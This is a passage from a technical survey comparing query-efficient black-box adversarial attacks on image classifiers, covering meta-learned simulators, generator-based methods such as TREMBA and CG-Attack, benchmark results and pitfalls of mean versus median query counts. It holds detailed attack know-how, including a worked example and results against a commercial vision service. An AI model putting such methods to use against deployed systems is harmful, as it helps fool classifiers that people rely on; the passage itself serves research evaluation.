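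In untargeted attacks on all the undefended targets, the Simulator Attack used 13% to 55% fewer queries than the bandit attack. These results don't support the reduction of "several orders of magnitude" claimed in the paper's abstract. The attack also needed fewer queries than P-RGF, which used a single ordinary surrogate, on every undefended target except the CIFAR-10 PyramidNet-272, where it needed more in both norms.

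Targeted attacks need to query the target model more often. In ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, querying it at every third step used 6% to 15% fewer queries than the bandit attack. Querying it at every fifth step saved more, but the success rate fell by one to two percentage points. In targeted ℓ2 attacks on Tiny ImageNet, the savings were 28% to 30%, and the success rate rose by 5 to 13 points.

The attack actually saves less than 72% of queries because each simulated step replaces less than one real step. On WRN-28, the ℓ2 attack averages 48 queries, which corresponds to about 24 real steps and 56 simulated ones, while the bandit attack takes 54 real steps. The 56 simulated steps therefore replaced about 30 real ones, or roughly half a step each. In the ℓ∞ attack, by the same estimate, nearly 900 simulated steps replaced about 70 real ones.

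### Does the advance training matter?

Both attacks combine advance training with adaptation to the target. An attacker can isolate the effect of adaptation by starting from a network with random parameters.

Ma and colleagues did this for ℓ2 attacks on PyramidNet-272. The bandit attack averaged 151 queries, compared with 105 for an untrained Simulator, 102 for one trained in the ordinary way on the same recordings, and 92 for the meta-learned one. More than three quarters of the saving therefore required no advance training. Training mattered more on hard images, reducing the largest number of queries for any image from 1,470 to 834.

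The small step size may explain why even an untrained network saves so many queries. Each step moves the image by only 0.1, so reaching the bound of 4.6 takes at least 46 steps, or 92 queries for the bandit attack and 34 for the Simulator Attack. On WRN-28, the bandit attack took 40 steps for the median image and the Simulator Attack took between 45 and 49, so both moved the image about equally far. Because successive gradients are similar, the bandit attack could also save queries by moving the image several times between measurements. Ma and colleagues don't report testing this, so one can't tell how much the Simulator's predictions contribute.

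The training contributed more in Meta Attack. Du and colleagues found that a trained autoencoder needed 30% fewer queries on average than an untrained one, with a success rate 7% higher. They ran further tests on handwritten digits:

| Autoencoder | Untargeted: queries | Untargeted: success | Targeted: queries | Targeted: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,721 | 91.2% | 3,040 | 89.5% |
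| Trained on one classifier | 1,899 | 100% | 2,905 | 100% |
| Meta-trained on true gradients | 1,103 | 100% | 1,971 | 100% |
| Meta-trained on estimated gradients | 1,130 | 100% | 2,105 | 100% |

Du and colleagues take this as evidence for meta-learning. But the comparison changes both the training method and the number of classifiers, and an autoencoder trained in the ordinary way on several classifiers might have done as well. In the last row, gradients estimated from queries to four other black-box models were almost as useful as true ones, which matters to an attacker who can't see inside the training models either. However, estimating a full gradient takes over 1,500 queries for each digit on each model.

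The autoencoder learns little that is specific to one dataset. When Du and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and used it against Tiny ImageNet models, or the other way round, untargeted attacks needed only 8% to 11% more queries. The autoencoder may have learned something general about gradients, or fine-tuning may account for most of the attack's performance whether or not the datasets match.

### Defended targets

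Du and colleagues did not test any defended models. Ma and colleagues ran ℓ∞ attacks on several. They first retrained the Simulator without ResNets because the defended models were built on a ResNet-50.

Two of the defences clean each image before classifying it. Against one of these, ComDefend, the Simulator Attack succeeded on 54.9% of CIFAR-10 images with an average of 433 queries. The bandit attack succeeded on 44.7% with an average of 786.

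Against adversarially trained models, by contrast, the bandit attack succeeded more often than the Simulator Attack, fooling the model on 34.8% of images against 32.3% on CIFAR-10, 44.9% against 35.6% on CIFAR-100, and 49.0% against 42.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The Simulator Attack had the lower average query count on all three datasets (1,529 against 1,941 on CIFAR-10), but over successful attacks only. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the Simulator Attack needed more queries per success than the bandit attack, by 9% on CIFAR-10, 24% on Tiny ImageNet and 40% on CIFAR-100.

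### What the preparation costs

The attacker has to find or train more than a dozen classifiers for the target's task before preparing a Simulator. Besides the 72 hours of GPU time, the training uses 30,000 recordings of 100 image pairs each, or six million images in total. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the images would take up about 74 gigabytes for CIFAR-10 and 6.4 terabytes at the input size of Inception-v3.

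Neither paper reports experiments on anything larger than Tiny ImageNet. Ma and colleagues argue that a small autoencoder can't predict a large gradient map well, whereas the Simulator predicts only one score per class, whatever the size of the image. That is plausible, but in untargeted ℓ∞ attacks, the Simulator already reduced the number of queries relative to the bandit attack by less on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

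An attacker can avoid the problem by learning how to search instead of how classifiers respond. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) keeps Square Attack but uses two tiny networks to choose the size and colour of each square. Their inputs are the number of queries made so far and how often recent changes succeeded, so neither network depends on the image size or the number of classes. Training them requires only one classifier with known gradients, and the paper uses an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

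On 16 other robust CIFAR-10 models, the share of images still classified correctly after 500 queries was on average 4.3 percentage points lower with the learned choices than with the better of two hand-designed schedules. The difference shrank to 0.4 points after 5,000 queries. On one of these models, the learned version needed 500 queries to match the original schedule's result after 1,000.

The learned attack also worked on ImageNet without retraining. In targeted attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, 62.5% of all images withstood 2,500 queries with the original schedule and 27.8% with the learned one. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the gain was about two percentage points. In a test on one robust CIFAR-10 model, learning to choose the size of the squares accounted for nearly all of the gain after 500 and 1,000 queries. The learned colours accounted for a larger share later,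 with 0.8 of the 1.8 points gained after 2,500 queries and all of the 0.3 points gained after 5,000.

### Attackers that learn by reinforcement

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, mention two attacks, RLAB and QTRL, that train such a program in advance, but their own attack, RIBA, starts from scratch on every image. RIBA has two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor holds a probability distribution over perturbations and draws the next one to try. The critic is a small network that learns from the target's outputs to predict how well a perturbation will do, so it acts as a surrogate for the target on that one image. After each query, RIBA trains the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times without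 further queries.

RIBA averaged 107 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, compared with 147 for Square Attack, but Krone and colleagues had tuned RIBA's settings on the same type of model and dataset. On ImageNet, RIBA averaged more queries than Square Attack on Inception-v3 (239 against 221) and ViT-B/16 (311 against 204), though its median on ViT-B/16 was lower (79 against 102). Against a robust CIFAR-10 model, RIBA succeeded on 18% of 100 images, the same as white-box PGD. This is a good result for an attack without advance training, but Krone and colleagues didn't run Square Attack on that model.

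*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps what the program learns from one image to the next. Its hard-label attack tries to change as few colour values as possible. It starts from a misclassified image and restores groups of values to their originals, undoing any restoration that makes the target answer correctly. The program chooses the size of the groups and the order to try them in. For example, if 3,072 values differ from the original, it can choose groups of about 13, 7 or 4.

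After the program trained on 40 images, the median number of changed values fell from 165 to 23 in a test on a fixed set of images with learning switched off. When targeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 could change at most 0.5% of the values, RLGPA succeeded on 75.5% of images and SparseEvo, an evolutionary search, succeeded on 29.0%. As in Yatsura's attack, the program receives information only about the progress of the search, not about the image.

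Work on Android malware suggests that a learned attacker loses some of its advantage when the target is unfamiliar. *REPLICANT* (2026) trains a policy for disguising malware from detectors. When the surrogate had the same design as the target, the policy averaged 3.6 queries, 45% fewer than the strongest earlier attack. Across all 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target, it averaged 7.4 queries, 20% fewer.

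Ordinary surrogates remain competitive with these newer attacks on image classifiers. Zheng and colleagues rank MCG, which uses meta-learning to train a perturbation generator, first among the score-based attacks in their benchmark. P-RGF, which needs no advance training beyond a surrogate classifier, came close.

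## Can a trained generator supply a smaller space to search?

A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code or embedding, into an image-sized output. If the output is a perturbation, the attacker can search over the code instead of the pixels. Tiling is a crude version of this that uses one number per tile and a fixed rule for enlarging the tiles.

As with tiling, a smaller space saves queries only if it keeps more of the target's gradient than a random space of the same size would. For a code of 1,568 numbers and an image of 150,528 numbers, the gradient's projection onto the smaller space must have a cosine similarity above about 0.10 with the full gradient, provided the generator roughly preserves lengths. To raise this similarity, the attacker trains the generator on perturbations that fool real classifiers.

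### TREMBA

Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-Based Embedding*, do this with an attack called TREMBA. An encoder E compresses the image x into an embedding z = E(x), and a decoder G expands the embedding into a perturbation:

δ = ε·tanh(G(z))

The tanh function keeps every entry between −1 and 1, so δ always stays within the ℓ∞ bound ε. For a 224 × 224 image, the encoder halves the width and height four times and ends with eight channels, which gives 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 numbers.

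The attacker trains both networks together on a surrogate. If F(x + δ)ⱼ is the surrogate's score for class j, the untargeted training loss is

max[ F(x + δ)_y − max_{j≠y} F(x + δ)ⱼ , −κ ]

The first term is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Training lowers this difference until a wrong class scores κ higher than the true class. Huang and Zhang set κ to 200 because perturbations that fool the surrogate by a wide margin transfer better. For a targeted attack on class t, the first term becomes the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t.

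The attack on the target starts at z = E(x) and runs NES on the embedding. In each round the attacker draws b = 20 codes νₖ from a Gaussian distribution with mean z and standard deviation σ, decodes each into a perturbed image, and queries the target. If Lₖ is the target's loss for code νₖ, computed in the same way as the training loss, the update is

z ← z − (η/b)·Σₖ Lₖ·(νₖ − z)/σ²

where η is the learning rate. The attacker never needs the decoder's gradient.

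In a small example, the image has four pixels, the embedding has two numbers, and ε = 0.05. The decoder turns (z₁, z₂) into (z₁, z₁, z₂, −z₂). At the original image, the true class leads by 0.80 on the target. This lead falls by 6 per unit added to either of the first two pixels, falls by 10 per unit added to the third, and rises by 10 per unit added to the fourth.

1. The encoder gives z = (1, 0.2). The decoder and tanh turn this into the perturbation (0.038, 0.038, 0.010, −0.010), which cuts the lead to 0.146.
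2. With σ = 0.1 and b = 2, the attacker happens to draw (1, 0.3) and (1, 0.1). The target's answers give leads of 0.052 and 0.243.
3. The weighted sum gives a slope of about −0.96 along z₂. With η = 0.5, the new embedding is (1, 0.68).
4. The new perturbation is (0.038, 0.038, 0.030, −0.030). The lead is now −0.25, so the target misclassifies the image.

### What TREMBA saves

Huang and Zhang trained their generators on 49,000 ImageNet images with four surrogates (VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet). They tested the generators on 1,000 other images, with ε = 0.03125 and a budget of 50,000 queries. The targeted attacks aimed at the class "tench", a fish. Each cell gives the average number of queries and the success rate. If an attack succeeded on fewer images than the most successful attack on that target, its average includes a penalty of 50,000 queries for each image of the shortfall.

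| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: NES | 924, 100% | 1,255, 100% | 1,235, 100% | 872, 99.9% |
| Untargeted: AutoZOOM | 5,184, 94.2% | 3,754, 96.3% | 4,567, 94.6% | 4,213, 95.4% |
| Untargeted: P-RGF, transferred start | 130, 100% | 371, 99.9% | 806, 99.2% | 522, 99.9% |
| Untargeted: TREMBA | 88, 100% | 183, 100% | 172, 100% | 61, 100% |
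| Targeted: NES | 12,283, 94.9% | 14,418, 93.9% | 12,538, 95.7% | 10,276, 97.8% |
| Targeted: AutoZOOM | 40,195, 25.8% | 39,681, 26.3% | 37,628, 32.0% | 39,689, 27.0% |
| Targeted: P-RGF, transferred start | 2,262, 98.1% | 6,309, 93.6% | 7,263, 94.7% | 10,048, 91.6% |
| Targeted: TREMBA | 853, 98.5% | 1,206, 96.4% | 1,124, 98.5% | 1,210, 99.2% |

In targeted attacks, TREMBA needed 62% to 88% fewer queries than P-RGF with a transferred start. Without the penalty for failures, it still needed 59% to 82% fewer.

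AutoZOOM serves as a control because Huang and Zhang ran it with an autoencoder trained only to reproduce photographs. It did worse than searching the pixels directly. When they shrank the autoencoder's code to 512 numbers, AutoZOOM's success rate in untargeted attacks fell to between 64% and 72%. A small code learned from ordinary photographs can therefore make the search less effective. The control isn't exact, because the autoencoder had a different design from TREMBA's generator.

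It is less clear how much of TREMBA's advantage comes from a good starting point and how much from a good search space. The training loss depends only on the perturbation decoded from each image's own embedding, not on neighbouring embeddings. Those neighbours probably also decode to useful perturbations because one decoder has to produce perturbations for 49,000 images. The targeted perturbations contain recognisable features of the target class, such as fish scales. Starting NES in pixel space from a transferred PGD example still took 6,854 to 9,375 queries in the targeted tests, so an ordinary transferred start is not enough to match TREMBA. But Huang and Zhang did not try starting a pixel-space search from TREMBA's first perturbation.

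They also attacked Google's Cloud Vision service, using ten images and up to 500 queries per image. TREMBA succeeded on nine images with an average of eight queries, while P-RGF with a transferred start succeeded on six and averaged 167. If these averages include the same penalty, P-RGF's successes took about one query each, and the whole difference between the averages comes from three images.

TREMBA needs a separate generator for each target class. Training one takes 500 passes over the 49,000 images, and an attacker who wants to be able to target any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have to train 1,000 of them. Huang and Zhang suggest a single generator that takes the class as an input, but leave it to future work. The generators are less tied to a particular perturbation bound, since those trained at ε = 0.03125 also beat the other attacks at 0.02 and 0.04.

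### Carrying over part of a generator

TREMBA keeps the decoder fixed and adjusts only the embedding. CG-Attack, which Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduce in *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, also adjusts how widely the search samples. It models the distribution of perturbations that fool a classifier on a given image. The model is a conditional normalising flow, a chain of invertible layers that turns Gaussian noise into a perturbation and takes the image x as an extra input:

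δ = g(z; x, φ), with z = μ + σ⊙z₀

Here z₀ is standard Gaussian noise, φ contains the parameters of the layers, and μ and σ set the centre and spread of z in each dimension.

Feng and colleagues reduce the dimension by generating only low-frequency DCT components. The flow can't reduce it, because invertible layers have inputs and outputs of the same size. It instead makes random draws more likely to produce perturbations that work.

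To train the flow, the method draws random perturbations within the bound and computes each one's loss on the surrogates. This loss, L, is zero if the perturbation succeeds and positive otherwise. The method then fits the flow to a distribution proportional to exp(−λL), where λ controls how strongly the distribution favours successful perturbations. This avoids running a white-box attack on every training image.

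The attacker reuses φ unchanged against the target. The centre μ starts at its surrogate value and σ starts at 1, and the attacker then refits both with CMA-ES, using the target's responses to batches of sampled perturbations. Feng and colleagues justify this by assuming that flows trained for two different classifiers have nearly the same φ, so that the classifiers differ mainly in μ and σ. Taken literally, this assumption is stricter than necessary, because the attack needs only the mappings to be similar, and networks with different parameters can compute the same function.

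One of their experiments tests this indirectly. They trained the surrogates on five of CIFAR-10's ten classes and the targets on the other five. CG-Attack still succeeded on at least 98.2% of images, and Feng and colleagues conclude that such differences don't significantly weaken transfer. However, its advantage over SignHunter, which uses no surrogate, shrank. CG-Attack needed 40% to 81% fewer queries than SignHunter when the surrogates and targets shared all their training data, but only 12% to 25% fewer when they were trained on separate classes.

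### Does the generator need adversarial examples?

*AdvFlow* (2020) presents an attack that uses a flow trained only on ordinary images. The attacker runs the flow backwards to find the image's code, then uses NES to find a shift in the code that makes the target misclassify the decoded image. After decoding, the attacker projects the result into the perturbation bound. The attack is also designed to keep changes inconspicuous. *Black-box Adversarial Example Generation with Normalizing Flows* (2020) describes a related attack and attributes its natural-looking results to how smoothly a flow's images change with the code.

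Feng and colleagues compared all three generators in untargeted ImageNet attacks with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. TREMBA and CG-Attack used the other three models in the table as surrogates for each target. Each cell gives the mean number of queries over successful attacks and the success rate.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,642, 91.2% | 1,725, 86.3% | 1,395, 81.6% | 1,473, 87.5% |
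| SignHunter | 278, 100% | 285, 100% | 219, 100% | 316, 100% |
| AdvFlow | 746, 96.7% | 695, 99.3% | 1,023, 95.5% | 894, 99.2% |
| TREMBA | 332, 100% | 247, 96.7% | 196, 97.6% | 272, 97.3% |
| CG-Attack | 210, 97.3% | 139, 100% | 77, 99.4% | 133, 99.3% |

AdvFlow needed 27% to 60% fewer queries than NES in pixel space and succeeded more often, so a model of ordinary images has some value. TREMBA needed 55% to 81% fewer queries than AdvFlow, and CG-Attack 72% to 92% fewer. This gap is only a rough measure of what adversarial training data add, because the attacks also use different networks and search methods. The gap also includes the value of having surrogates, since the adversarial data come from them. Training the same flow once on photographs and once on perturbations would be a cleaner test.

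The mean query counts make CG-Attack's advantage over SignHunter look larger than it is. On ResNet-18, CG-Attack failed on 2.7% of images, and counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises its average to about 475, well above SignHunter's 278. CG-Attack still averages fewer queries than SignHunter on the other three targets.

### Learning from one image to the next

CG-Attack starts each image with the same layers, regardless of what the attacker has learned from earlier images. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces MCG, which adds this experience to a similar flow. Each training task in MCG is an attack on a different image, whereas each task in Meta Attack and the Simulator Attack was a different classifier.

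Yin and colleagues first train the flow to reproduce PGD perturbations made on one surrogate. They then apply the Reptile rule from Meta Attack to batches of 16 images, with four adaptation steps per image. The attack on each new image has three stages.

1. Retrain the last three layers of the surrogate on the target's answers from earlier attacks.
2. Use this surrogate to adapt the flow to the new image, which takes no queries.
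3. Give the flow's output to an existing attack. Square Attack starts from one sampled perturbation, while NES and CG-Attack start from the whole distribution.

In untargeted ImageNet attacks, MCG cut Square Attack's mean number of queries by 41% to 70%, for example from 73 to 32 on ResNet-18 and from 211 to 124 on Inception-v3. In targeted attacks, the reduction was 19% to 32%. MCG hardly changed CG-Attack's query counts in targeted attacks, where the largest reduction was 3%. These experiments cover only ten ImageNet classes, and the flow was trained on images from the same ten, so the results don't show how well it would handle all 1,000.

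Yin and colleagues also measured how often the first perturbation worked and how many queries Square Attack then needed.

| Starting perturbation | ResNet-18: first-query success | ResNet-18: mean queries | VGG-16: first-query success | VGG-16: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow trained on PGD examples | 35.2% | 48.6 | 46.1% | 39.1 |
| MCG, fixed surrogate | 57.9% | 35.3 | 70.4% | 30.0 |
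| MCG, retrained surrogate | 60.1% | 31.7 | 71.3% | 24.8 |

Square Attack alone averaged 72.8 queries on ResNet-18 and 82.6 on VGG-16, so the flow trained on PGD examples accounts for 59% and 75% of the total saving. Retraining the surrogate accounts for only 9% on each target. The rest comes almost entirely from the meta-training stage, because the flow's first perturbation succeeds nearly as often without adaptation to the new image (56.8% on ResNet-18 and 70.0% on VGG-16). However, this stage also trains the flow to fool the surrogate directly instead of copying PGD, so ordinary training with the same loss might work as well.

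TREMBA needed far more queries in their rerun than in the original tests. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and ε = 0.05, untargeted attacks averaged 160 to 1,233 queries, compared with 8 to 27 in Huang and Zhang's tests at the same bound with four surrogates. The targets and training images also differed, so the number of surrogates may not be the only cause.

### Editing the image instead

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* introduces the Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA), in which a language model that accepts images writes instructions for editing a photograph and an existing image editor carries them out. ASA uses neither surrogates nor a generator trained for attacks. The edits change the background, the weather, or the materials and colours. The attacker queries the target with each edited image, gives the scores to the language model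 to improve its next proposals, and combines edits when the combination scores better. In a separate check, the language model rejects implausible results.

With at most 100 queries per image, ASA succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of images across eight ImageNet models. Its successful attacks averaged 6 to 14 queries. On Swin Transformer, it succeeded on 89.3% of images, compared with 23.8% for MCG. On ResNet-50, MCG's successful attacks used fewer queries than ASA's (4.2 against 9.1), but MCG succeeded less often (82.6% against 94.1%).

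ASA has no perturbation bound, so these figures don't show that language is a better guide than a surrogate. Replacing the background of a photograph changes far more than an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 would allow. On a similarity measure where 1 means identical, ASA's images scored 0.78 to 0.80, while the bounded generators' images scored 0.93 to 0.98. The results also rely on the language model to check that the main object is still recognisable.

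Successful instructions can also serve as a prior for other images. When the attacker applied them unchanged to new images of the same class, eleven models misclassified 42% to 44% of those images on average. These rates apparently include images the models would have misclassified without any edit, so the instructions' own effect is probably smaller.

### What a generator can't produce

In the four-pixel example, the decoder always moves the third and fourth pixels in opposite directions. Suppose a different target's lead fell by 10 for each unit added to either of these pixels and didn't depend on the first two. The two changes would cancel for every embedding, so the lead would stay at 0.80 however many queries the attacker made. Raising the third and fourth pixels by 0.05 each would fool this target, but the decoder can't produce that perturbation.

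TREMBA has the same limit on a larger scale. Its possible perturbations form a surface of at most 1,568 dimensions in a 150,528-dimensional space. This did little harm in Huang and Zhang's targeted ImageNet tests, where TREMBA had the highest success rate on all four targets, though it succeeded on only about half of the images or fewer against robust models. In Yin's rerun, TREMBA's targeted attacks on Inception-v3 succeeded on 13.3% of images. Square Attack succeeded on 99.0% with the same bound and budget, so adversarial images existed for nearly every photograph. But TREMBA's successes took an average of 9,462 of the 10,000 allowed queries, so many of its failures may be due to a slow search that needed a larger budget.

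The limit is less strict for a flow. Its layers are invertible, so in principle it can produce any perturbation in its low-frequency space, although some are very unlikely until the attacker has refitted μ and σ. ASA can make only changes that the language model can describe and the editor can draw. MCG avoids the limit when it supplies a starting point for Square Attack, which then searches the pixels directly. A poor starting point adds some queries but doesn't rule out any adversarial image.

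## How many queries do surrogates save when methods are compared alike?

Papers on these attacks use different targets, surrogates, perturbation bounds and settings, so their query counts are hard to compare. A fair comparison runs several attacks on the same images under the same limits. In the comparisons closest to this, surrogates usually save queries, but a better step size can save just as many.

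### Numbers from different papers

In *Back in Black*, Mahmood and colleagues (2021) collected published results for 20 black-box attacks without rerunning them. They warn that papers define success differently, since some require the attack to stay within a perturbation bound or a query budget and others don't. For example, they quote a success rate of 92.2% for Square Attack on Inception-v3 and 100% for ZO-ADMM, another score-based attack, but only Square Attack had to stay within a perturbation bound.

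Their tables show how much the bound matters. These are untargeted attacks on Inception-v3.

| Attack | Perturbation bound | Mean queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | ℓ2, 16.4 | 745 | 98.1% |
| Square Attack | ℓ2, 5 | 1,100 | 92.2% |
| P-RGF | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 812 | 97.3% |
| Square Attack | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 197 | 99.7% |

In the ℓ2 rows, P-RGF seems to need fewer queries than Square Attack, but its bound is more than three times as large. At the same ℓ∞ bound, Square Attack needs 76% fewer queries than P-RGF, though it uses no surrogate. Even this comparison is rough, because the two results come from separate papers.

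Huang and Zhang tested two of the collected attacks, TREMBA and P-RGF, in the same experiments. On ResNet-34 with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, TREMBA averaged 27 queries in untargeted attacks and P-RGF averaged 328. In targeted attacks, the averages were 443 and 5,498. TREMBA therefore used about 92% fewer queries in both settings. Since both attacks use surrogates, this difference shows how much the way an attack uses its surrogate matters, but it doesn't measure how many queries a surrogate saves compared with having none.

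### Twenty-nine attacks in one benchmark

For BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues reran 16 score-based and 13 hard-label attacks. On ImageNet they used 1,000 images, one from each class, and five undefended targets: ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-v3, ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16. They limited perturbations to 0.03 in ℓ∞ or 3 in ℓ2. They allowed untargeted attacks 10,000 queries and targeted attacks 100,000, because most targeted attacks would not have fooled the target on a single image with 10,000.

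Five of the score-based attacks combine queries with surrogates: P-RGF, Subspace Attack, BASES, CG-Attack and MCG. In untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on ResNet-50, all but Subspace Attack reached high success rates with fewer queries than any attack without a surrogate. CISA, which came first among the hard-label attacks, also uses a surrogate. It makes a transferred example, then uses queries and surrogate gradients to bring that example closer to the original image.

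The ranking is unlikely to depend on which photographs the benchmark included, because the order of the attacks stayed the same when Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with five random sets of 1,000 images. It could depend on the settings, though, since they used those recommended in each original paper wherever possible. They plot the query counts but don't calculate how many queries a surrogate saves. The ranking doesn't show this either, because the attacks also differ in their search methods and in how much training they need beforehand.

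P-RGF ranks above Square Attack in the benchmark, although Square Attack did much better in the collected results. The benchmark is better evidence because it tested both attacks on the same images and under the same limits. Still, P-RGF doesn't always beat attacks that don't use a surrogate, as the Bayesian optimisation experiments showed.

### How much of the progress was tuning?

Lord and colleagues compared GFCS with earlier surrogate-based attacks in untargeted tests, using the same 2,000 images, perturbation bound and query budget for every attack on a given target. The table gives the median number of queries with ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

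| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, original settings | 128 | 62 | 282 |
| P-RGF, settings taken from RGF with ODS | 48 | 16 | 90 |
| RGF with ODS | 44 | 33 | 77 |
| SimBA with ODS, step length 0.2 | 117 | 91.5 | 275 |
| SimBA with ODS, step length 2.0 | 15 | 11 | 36 |
| SimBA++ | 30 | 5 | 59 |
| LeBA | 8 | not completed | 27 |
| GFCS | 6 | 4 | 18 |

Changing P-RGF's settings cut its median query count by 63% to 74%, and a longer step cut the median for SimBA with ODS by 87% to 88%. Neither change gave the attacker new information about the target. On VGG-16, P-RGF with its original settings needs about three times as many queries as RGF with ODS, but the two are nearly equal when they use the same settings. On ResNet-50, P-RGF does better than RGF with ODS when the settings match.

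Part of the difference comes from the number of directions the attacker measures before each step. RGF with ODS uses ten, while P-RGF originally used 50. With ten directions and one query at the current image, each step takes 11 queries, so the medians of 33, 44 and 77 correspond to three, four and seven steps. With 50 directions, a single step would take more queries than most of the medians in the table.

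The step length also accounts for most of GFCS's apparent lead over SimBA with ODS. On VGG-16, the median query count is 117 for SimBA with ODS and 6 for GFCS, a factor of 19.5. The longer step alone reduces the median from 117 to 15, a factor of 7.8. Trying the surrogate's loss gradient before the ODS directions reduces it further to 6, a factor of 2.5. This second gain is still substantial, and the corresponding factor is 2.8 on ResNet-50 and 2 on Inception-v3.

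GFCS may have had an advantage in this comparison. Lord and colleagues chose its step length by trying several values against the same three target networks, though on separate images. They list only one setting each for SimBA++ and LeBA, which might also improve with tuning. However, LeBA's medians leave out the queries it used beforehand to retrain its surrogate on 1,000 other images.

Lord and colleagues also corrected a fault in some of the published code. Inception-v3 takes images 299 pixels wide, but some attacks passed these without resizing to surrogates trained on images 224 pixels wide. Every object was then at the wrong scale for the surrogates, which made their gradients less useful. Lord and colleagues added a resizing step to all the attacks, so their results can differ from the original ones even with the same settings.

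Their comparison included Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, as a baseline. They plotted its results but didn't list its median. GFCS fooled more images within a small number of queries on all three targets. This shows that a well-tuned attack with a surrogate can beat a strong attack without one, but not how much of the difference is due to the surrogate.

### What the mean and the median leave out

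Query counts usually have a long tail, meaning most images need few queries but a small number need very many. Suppose an attack on 100 images needs 6 queries each for 60 of them, 100 each for 35, and 4,000 each for the remaining five. The median is 6, but the mean is 239 because the five hardest images take 84% of the queries.

If the attacker gives up after 1,000 queries, the attack fails on those five images. It then uses an average of 89 queries per image, including the failures, and produces five fewer adversarial examples. But the mean over successful attacks falls from 239 to 41, which makes the attack look almost six times as efficient.

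The same effect hides part of the bandit attack's advantage over NES. In the ℓ∞ tests by Ilyas and colleagues, the bandit attack averaged 36% fewer queries than NES when each mean covered that attack's own successes, but 59% fewer on the images that NES solved. If the bandit attack solved all of those images, it must have averaged about 2,900 queries on the harder images that only it solved.

Counting each failure as 10,000 queries is another way to include the hard images. The averages then become 3,570 for NES and 1,526 for the bandit attack, a saving of 57%. An average of this kind can be read from a curve of success against budget. If S(b) is the share of images fooled within b queries and B is the budget, the average is

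Σ [1 − S(b)], summed from b = 0 to B − 1

This is the area above the curve. The median is the number of queries at which the curve reaches 50%. The whole curve is more informative than either number because it shows which attack is best for any budget up to B.

A median can also leave out failures, depending on which images it covers. Zheng and colleagues calculate the mean and median over successful attacks only. Lord and colleagues include failures in their medians, so an attack that fails on more than half of the images has no median. This happened on Inception-v3 when they removed the ODS steps from GFCS.

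Even a median over all images describes only the easier half. With P-RGF's original settings on Inception-v3, Lord and colleagues found a median of 282 queries, while Cheng and colleagues had reported a mean of 745 with the same surrogate, bound and budget. The choice of statistic can also change how much an improvement seems to help. On VGG-16, LeBA's retrained surrogate cut the median of SimBA++ from 30 queries to 8, or 73%. In a similar test by Yang and colleagues, a retrained surrogate cut the mean by only 2%. This could be because retraining helps on easy images but does little for the hard ones that dominate the mean, though other differences between the experiments may contribute.

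### When the ranking changes

The choice of surrogates can change which of two attacks needs fewer queries. Lord and colleagues repeated their tests with four surrogates instead of ResNet-152. On Inception-v3, RGF with ODS needed a median of 77 queries with ResNet-152, and the retuned P-RGF needed 90. With the four surrogates, RGF with ODS still needed 77, but P-RGF needed 60.

More surrogates didn't always help. Against ResNet-50, P-RGF, RGF with ODS and SimBA with ODS all had higher median query counts with four surrogates than with ResNet-152 alone, probably because ResNet-152 is so similar to the target. Brau and colleagues criticise earlier tests of ensemble attacks for ignoring how the choice of surrogates affects transfer.

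The best attack also depends on the query budget. On Inception-v3 with one surrogate, GFCS has a lower median query count than RGF with ODS (18 against 77), so it is the better choice for an attacker who can make only a few dozen queries. But with a limit of 10,000 queries per image, GFCS failed on 28 of 2,000 images and RGF with ODS failed on one. Those 28 failures add 140 queries per image to GFCS's average. Lord and colleagues suggest using RGF with ODS as the fallback in GFCS, which would probably combine the low median with fewer failures.

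Tighter perturbation bounds make attacks harder but don't necessarily increase the advantage of a surrogate. When Zheng and colleagues set the ℓ∞ bound to 1/255, MCG and Square Attack both succeeded on 31% of images, the highest rate at that bound. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% of images and every other attack succeeded on all of them. The success rate can therefore separate the best attacks only at bounds between these extremes. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless write that four of the surrogate-based attacks outperformed the others at every bound.

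Untargeted attacks on ordinary ImageNet models have become so easy that they no longer separate the best methods. In the rerun by Lord and colleagues, every complete attack succeeded on at least 95.1% of images. On ResNet-50, GFCS needed a median of 4 queries and SimBA++ needed 5, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5, so the difference could be due to chance. In their CIFAR-10 tests, every attack fooled the target on every image well within the query budget.

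The choice of targets makes this worse. Zheng and colleagues found that ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were generally easier to attack than the other three ImageNet models. Researchers would learn more from newer architectures, targeted attacks and tighter bounds. With an ℓ2 bound of 5, for example, GFCS still led at low query counts but levelled off at a slightly lower success rate than some of its rivals. The hardest images could also help separate methods. Zheng and colleagues found some images on which nearly every attack failed or needed very many queries, and these tended to lie far from the target's decision boundary.

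### Adding a surrogate to the same search

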